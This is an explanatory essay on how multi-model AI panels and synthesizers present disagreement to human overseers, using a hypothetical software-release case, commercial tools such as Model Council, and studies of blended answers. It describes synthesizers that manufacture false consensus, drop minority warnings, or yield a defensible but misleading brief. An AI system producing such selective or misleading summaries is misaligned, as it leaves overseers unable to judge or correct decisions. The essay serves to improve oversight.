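A vote count doesn't show why answers differ. One of the tax questions asked whether Alice was related to Bob in the way described by a rule about "a son or daughter of a brother or sister of the taxpayer". The answer was no in eight attempts and yes in four. The eight relied on the assumption that Alice was the taxpayer, but the taxpayer was Bob, and Alice was his brother's daughter. An overseer who sees only "8 to 4" will probably go with the eight. Showing the overseer that the answers differ on who the taxpayer is would let them reread the question and settle it.

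The graph can also create false consensus. Human checkers judged that only 83 percent of the pairs of steps the system had merged made the same claim. By their judgment, about one merger in six counted different claims as agreement. The system also weights each step by the share of attempts that state it, multiplied by the weight of the steps it rests on. Suppose that each side in the running case has one fact, one conclusion and one answer. The majority's answer gets a weight of 0.75³, or 0.42, and D's gets 0.25³, or 0.016. This turns a 3 to 1 vote into 27 to 1, even though nothing is wrong with D's fact and the others missed it only because they didn't look. Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge that their weights measure how many attempts support a step, not whether it is correct. A company could copy the layout and leave out the weights.

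The company could also find the deciding point by experiment instead of relying on a synthesizer to pick it. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reviews systems that display many alternative analyses of one question, some of which use numbers or colours to show how much each choice changes the outcome. The company could rerun A with the recovery code in its prompt, and then with different assumptions about past releases. If the code moves A's estimate from 10 to 60 percent and the assumptions move it by only two percentage points, the overseer should read about the code.

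### What commercial tools show

Microsoft and Perplexity each offer a tool called Model Council. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes the company's version. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report on the user's question. A judge model then writes a cover letter that explains where the reports agree, where they diverge (including in "magnitude, framing, or interpretation"), and what each contributes that the other doesn't. Microsoft keeps both full reports available beside the cover letter, and offers Council only through an early-access programme called Frontier.

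Users have to choose Council. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the default is a mode called Critique, in which GPT drafts one report and Claude reviews and improves it. Claude can correct a claim in the draft, and the reader then gets a better report without learning that the models disagreed.

Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026, according to a Thomson Reuters series on AI advice that preserves disagreement. Three models answer the same question. A synthesizer then "resolves conflicts where possible" and produces one answer that keeps some of the differences, according to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*. Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* describes the result as highlighting "consensus and conflicts for a higher-confidence answer", though a conflict would often be a good reason for lower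 confidence.

Smaller tools vary more. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* describes a tool that sends code to models from several companies and shows developers where the models agree, where they disagree and what only one of them raised. Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* describes a phone app that flags disagreements between three models but accepts only information "supported by consensus". Applied strictly, that rule would remove D's objection from the answer because only D read the recovery code.

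Microsoft's design gives the synthesizer the least power, since a reader who doubts the cover letter can open both reports. But the cover letter is meant to spare most readers from doing that. The judge decides which differences are worth mentioning, and it may report as agreement a claim that both models took from the same web page. It could also put a real conflict under the wrong heading. For example, a synthesizer could list D's objection as a "unique contribution" because A, B and C never discussed interrupted saves and so wrote nothing that contradicts D. The overseer might then take the objection for an interesting addition when it is a reason not to release.

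A synthesizer that writes a single answer can lose more. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), an answer blended from several models' answers lost to a single model's answer in 82 percent of comparisons, because blending turned the best candidate into a compromise. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report that blended answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from just one model. Synthesizers may also get worse over several rounds. Zhu and colleagues found that their medical systems relied on an agent's role instead of its evidence in 35 percent of first syntheses and 69 percent of third ones, although only the harder cases reached a third synthesis.

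A synthesizer can still do better than a vote. *PoTRE* (2026) looked at questions on which one of four agents had the right answer and two or more of the others agreed on a wrong one. A majority vote would get all of these wrong. A model that read the agents' answers recovered the right one in 22 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model. That helps a system that has to answer by itself, but an overseer who saw only the synthesized answer would have received a wrong one most of the time, even though one agent had been right.

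Microsoft's launch post includes test results for Critique but none for Council. On 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than the same product with a single model. Those tests grade the report, but Council's value depends on what people do after they read that two models disagree. Neither Microsoft nor Perplexity appears to have published a test of how people respond.

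### Three policies and one exception

Sasahara and colleagues propose to compare three ways of presenting a panel's yes-or-no answers:

- every adviser's answer
- every adviser's answer, with the vote margin and an estimated confidence
- one openly reconciled answer, with an estimated confidence and access to the full panel

Researchers would measure how accurate people's judgments are, whether people rely on the panel as much as the vote warrants, and how much effort they spend reconciling the answers. Under each policy, the system would also explain how often a good panel splits, so that a reliable majority doesn't look doubtful just because the vote wasn't unanimous.

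For the release, that explanation might read, "Four good reviewers split three to one about half the time." This would reassure an overseer who is new to panels, but too much in this case, because the figure assumes independent reviewers and A, B and C all relied on the same tests. The weakness of the reconciled answer is that readers may ignore a conflict once they have seen an overall verdict, as Mishra and colleagues' participants seemed to do with used cars.

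The three policies differ in how much the system merges, but none requires it to give a dissenter's reason. Under the first two, the overseer might learn only that D voted "defect".

Sasahara and colleagues cover part of this gap by making an exception for a minority's warning of serious risk, which always stays visible. The exception depends on how bad the outcome would be, not on how many advisers expect it, so D's warning would stay even if a hundred reasoners disagreed. But if the synthesizer decides what counts as serious, it may drop a warning because it finds it unconvincing. The company can avoid that by defining "serious" in advance by cost, for example as any fault that would cost more than a delay.

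### The finished brief

The table below contains two briefs on the same release. In this hypothetical example, A and B run on the same model, and the company chose in January to use the mean as its averaging rule.

| | Useful brief | Misleading brief |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the chance that version 6 will lose or corrupt customer records within 90 days, including in a power cut? | Is version 6 ready for release? |
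| Estimates | Before discussion: A 10%, B 15%, C 18%, D 70%. All four still give the same figures. | Three of the four reasoners see little risk. |
| Pooled estimate | 28% (the mean, our rule since January). We hold a release above 25%. | The combined estimate is 16.5%, below our 25% threshold. |
| Why D differs | All four agree that version 6 passed its tests. The tests never interrupt a save. Only D read the code that recovers from an interruption, and D thinks it can lose the record. | One reasoner has some concerns about recovery. |
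| Shared models and sources | A and B run on the same model. A, B and C rely on the same test results. | Four reasoners reviewed the release separately. |
| What would settle it | An engineer interrupts the system during saves. If every record survives, D expects to go down to 15%. If one disappears, D expects to go up to 99%. | Version 6 passed every automated test. |
| Costs | A serious defect in service: $400,000. Holding: $100,000. The check: $5,000 and one afternoon. | Holding would cost $100,000. |

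Every statement in the misleading brief is defensible. The combined estimate is the median, which is a reasonable way to merge estimates but isn't the company's rule. The reasoners did work separately. Still, an overseer who got this brief would release version 6 that afternoon.

With the useful brief, the overseer doesn't have to decide whom to believe. If the check would settle the question completely, testing first is the cheapest choice whenever the chance of a defect is between about 2 and 95 percent, and all four estimates are in that range. The brief takes about a minute to read.

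The pooled estimate comes after the individual ones so that the overseer doesn't read a verdict first. The line about shared models is there because people find repetition persuasive. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said that seeing ChatGPT give the same answer several times made them more confident in it. Two estimates from one model could have the same effect on her.

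The longest entry is about who looked at what, because evidence can matter more than the number of reasoners on each side. Azhar and Warren describe an Anthropic experiment in which, as in the hiring task, only one or a few of the four agents held the decisive facts. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 percent of runs, though Mythos 5 did in about 85 percent. A single agent given all the evidence was right nearly every time.

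A language model needs to write very little of this brief. A program can copy the question, the estimates, the models and the costs from the company's records and calculate the mean. D can supply its reason and check before any discussion, and the program can paste them in unchanged. The language model then only has to write the agreed facts, which A, B, C and D can each confirm. The brief should also link to the four full analyses, at least for the engineer.

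If all four reasoners had answered between 10 and 18 percent, the row about D would instead show what none of them examined. A program can partly fill in that row too, by comparing the files changed in version 6 with the files the reasoners opened.

### When should a disagreement interrupt her?

An overseer with 300 releases a year can't read 300 briefs with equal care. One rule would interrupt her only when at least one credible estimate is on the other side of her threshold from the decision the company would otherwise make. She would review fewer releases than if she looked at every disagreement, since most releases have one. She would also see a lone credible warning that, depending on the averaging rule, might never reach her if she looked only when the pooled estimate crossed her threshold.

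How well this works depends on how often reasoners object. Suppose that 30 of the 300 releases have a serious defect, and that each of four independent reasoners objects to 60 percent of defective releases and 10 percent of sound ones. The company could wait for one, two or three objections:

| Objections needed | Interruptions a year | Defective releases caught | Defective releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
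| One | 122 | 29 | 1 |
| Two | 39 | 25 | 5 |
| Three | 15 | 14 | 16 |

If one objection is enough to trigger a check, about three quarters of the interruptions are false alarms. This rule is still the cheapest of the three at the running case's prices. Compared with waiting for a second objection, it leads to about 83 more checks, which cost roughly $417,000, and catches four to five more defects, which saves about $1.4 million. Waiting for a second objection would be cheaper only if a check cost more than about $16,600. Real reasoners share blind spots, so the company would catch fewer defects than this under any of the rules.

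The overseer would probably start skimming the objections after the fiftieth false alarm, but most of these cases don't need her. The company can send any objection that comes with a cheap test straight to an engineer, and interrupt her only if the test fails, can't settle the matter, or costs more than an agreed amount. She would then see about 30 cases a year, most of them real.

"Credible" needs a definition, or a reasoner that objects to everything will take up the engineer's whole week. NASA's rules for human dissent are a reasonable start. Its *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* rule out objections of the form "I would prefer…" or "I would not do it that way". *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that the dissenter judges important enough for timely review by higher-level managers. The dispute can go up to NASA's Administrator.

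The company shouldn't let AI reasoners make that judgment alone. An engineer who takes a complaint over the boss's head risks some goodwill, which discourages frivolous complaints, but a model has no similar deterrent. The company could instead apply the rule for appointed critics, which requires an objection to name one fault and one test, and consult each reasoner's record of past dissents. It should be slow to silence a reasoner because of a poor record, though, since a lone objection in the example above is worth checking even though it is right only about 5 percent of the time.

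When the memo goes to the next level of management, NASA also notifies the level above that, a practice worth copying. If D's objection went to the overseer and a notice went to her manager, a colleague impatient to release couldn't easily suppress the objection.

### Won't she just pick the analysis she likes?

Someone who receives four analyses can choose the one that supports what she already wanted to do. Microsoft comes close to recommending this when it says Council's users can "choose the output (or combine insights) with higher confidence". An overseer under pressure to release could quote A's 10 percent, call D an outlier and believe she had consulted a panel.

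A merged answer, however, gives that freedom to whoever chose the averaging rule or wrote the synthesizer's prompt, and their choice is harder to see than the overseer's. If she sides with A against D, the brief at least records that she knew about D.

The company can also have the overseer commit to how she will decide before she knows which answer she would like. Some of the systems in *Agentic Path Maps* show only the choices that the analysts faced and reveal the results when the user asks for them. The overseer could first read that the reasoners differ over whether to trust tests that never interrupt a save. She would then write down whether that gap matters and what test result would make her hold the release before seeing the four estimates. This takes a few extra minutes, so it makes sense only for expensive decisions. For the rest, the company can ask her to explain in one sentence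 whenever she overrides its usual rule, and compare those explanations with what happened later.

### Disagreements about values

Some disagreements would remain even if every reasoner knew all the facts. Sasahara and colleagues limit their framework to questions with a true answer, such as whether two drugs interact, and exclude questions such as whether a policy is fair. They warn that a system handling millions of queries can hide legitimate disagreement if it treats a contested issue as settled.

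Suppose the engineer runs the check, every record survives, and all four reasoners now put the chance of a serious defect at 12 percent. A recommends releasing, because the expected cost of $48,000 is less than the $100,000 cost of a delay. D still recommends holding, arguing that those figures count only the company's losses and that the customers whose records might vanish never agreed to the risk. A successful release wouldn't show that D was wrong. If the company recorded D's advice as a false alarm, it would penalise D for caring about the customers and would then give D's next technical warning less weight.

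The company should therefore score only the probabilities, not the recommendations. It can check estimates like D's 12 percent against outcomes over many releases, but it can't check D's view of what the company owes its customers that way. For the same reason, the brief shouldn't average the recommendations or report them as a vote. It can give each position in a sentence or two and identify who would bear the loss and who has the authority to decide. That person may not be the overseer if her threshold was never meant to cover harm to customers.

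People can also abuse this distinction. Before the check, a manager might have dismissed D's 70 percent as excessive caution, a matter of temperament that no test could settle. One way to find out whether the manager is right is to ask D what observation would change its estimate. If D names the interrupted save, the dispute is at least partly about facts, and the engineer should run the test. Sasahara and colleagues would not let an AI system decide alone whether a question has a factual answer, and the manager who wants the release shouldn't decide it alone either.
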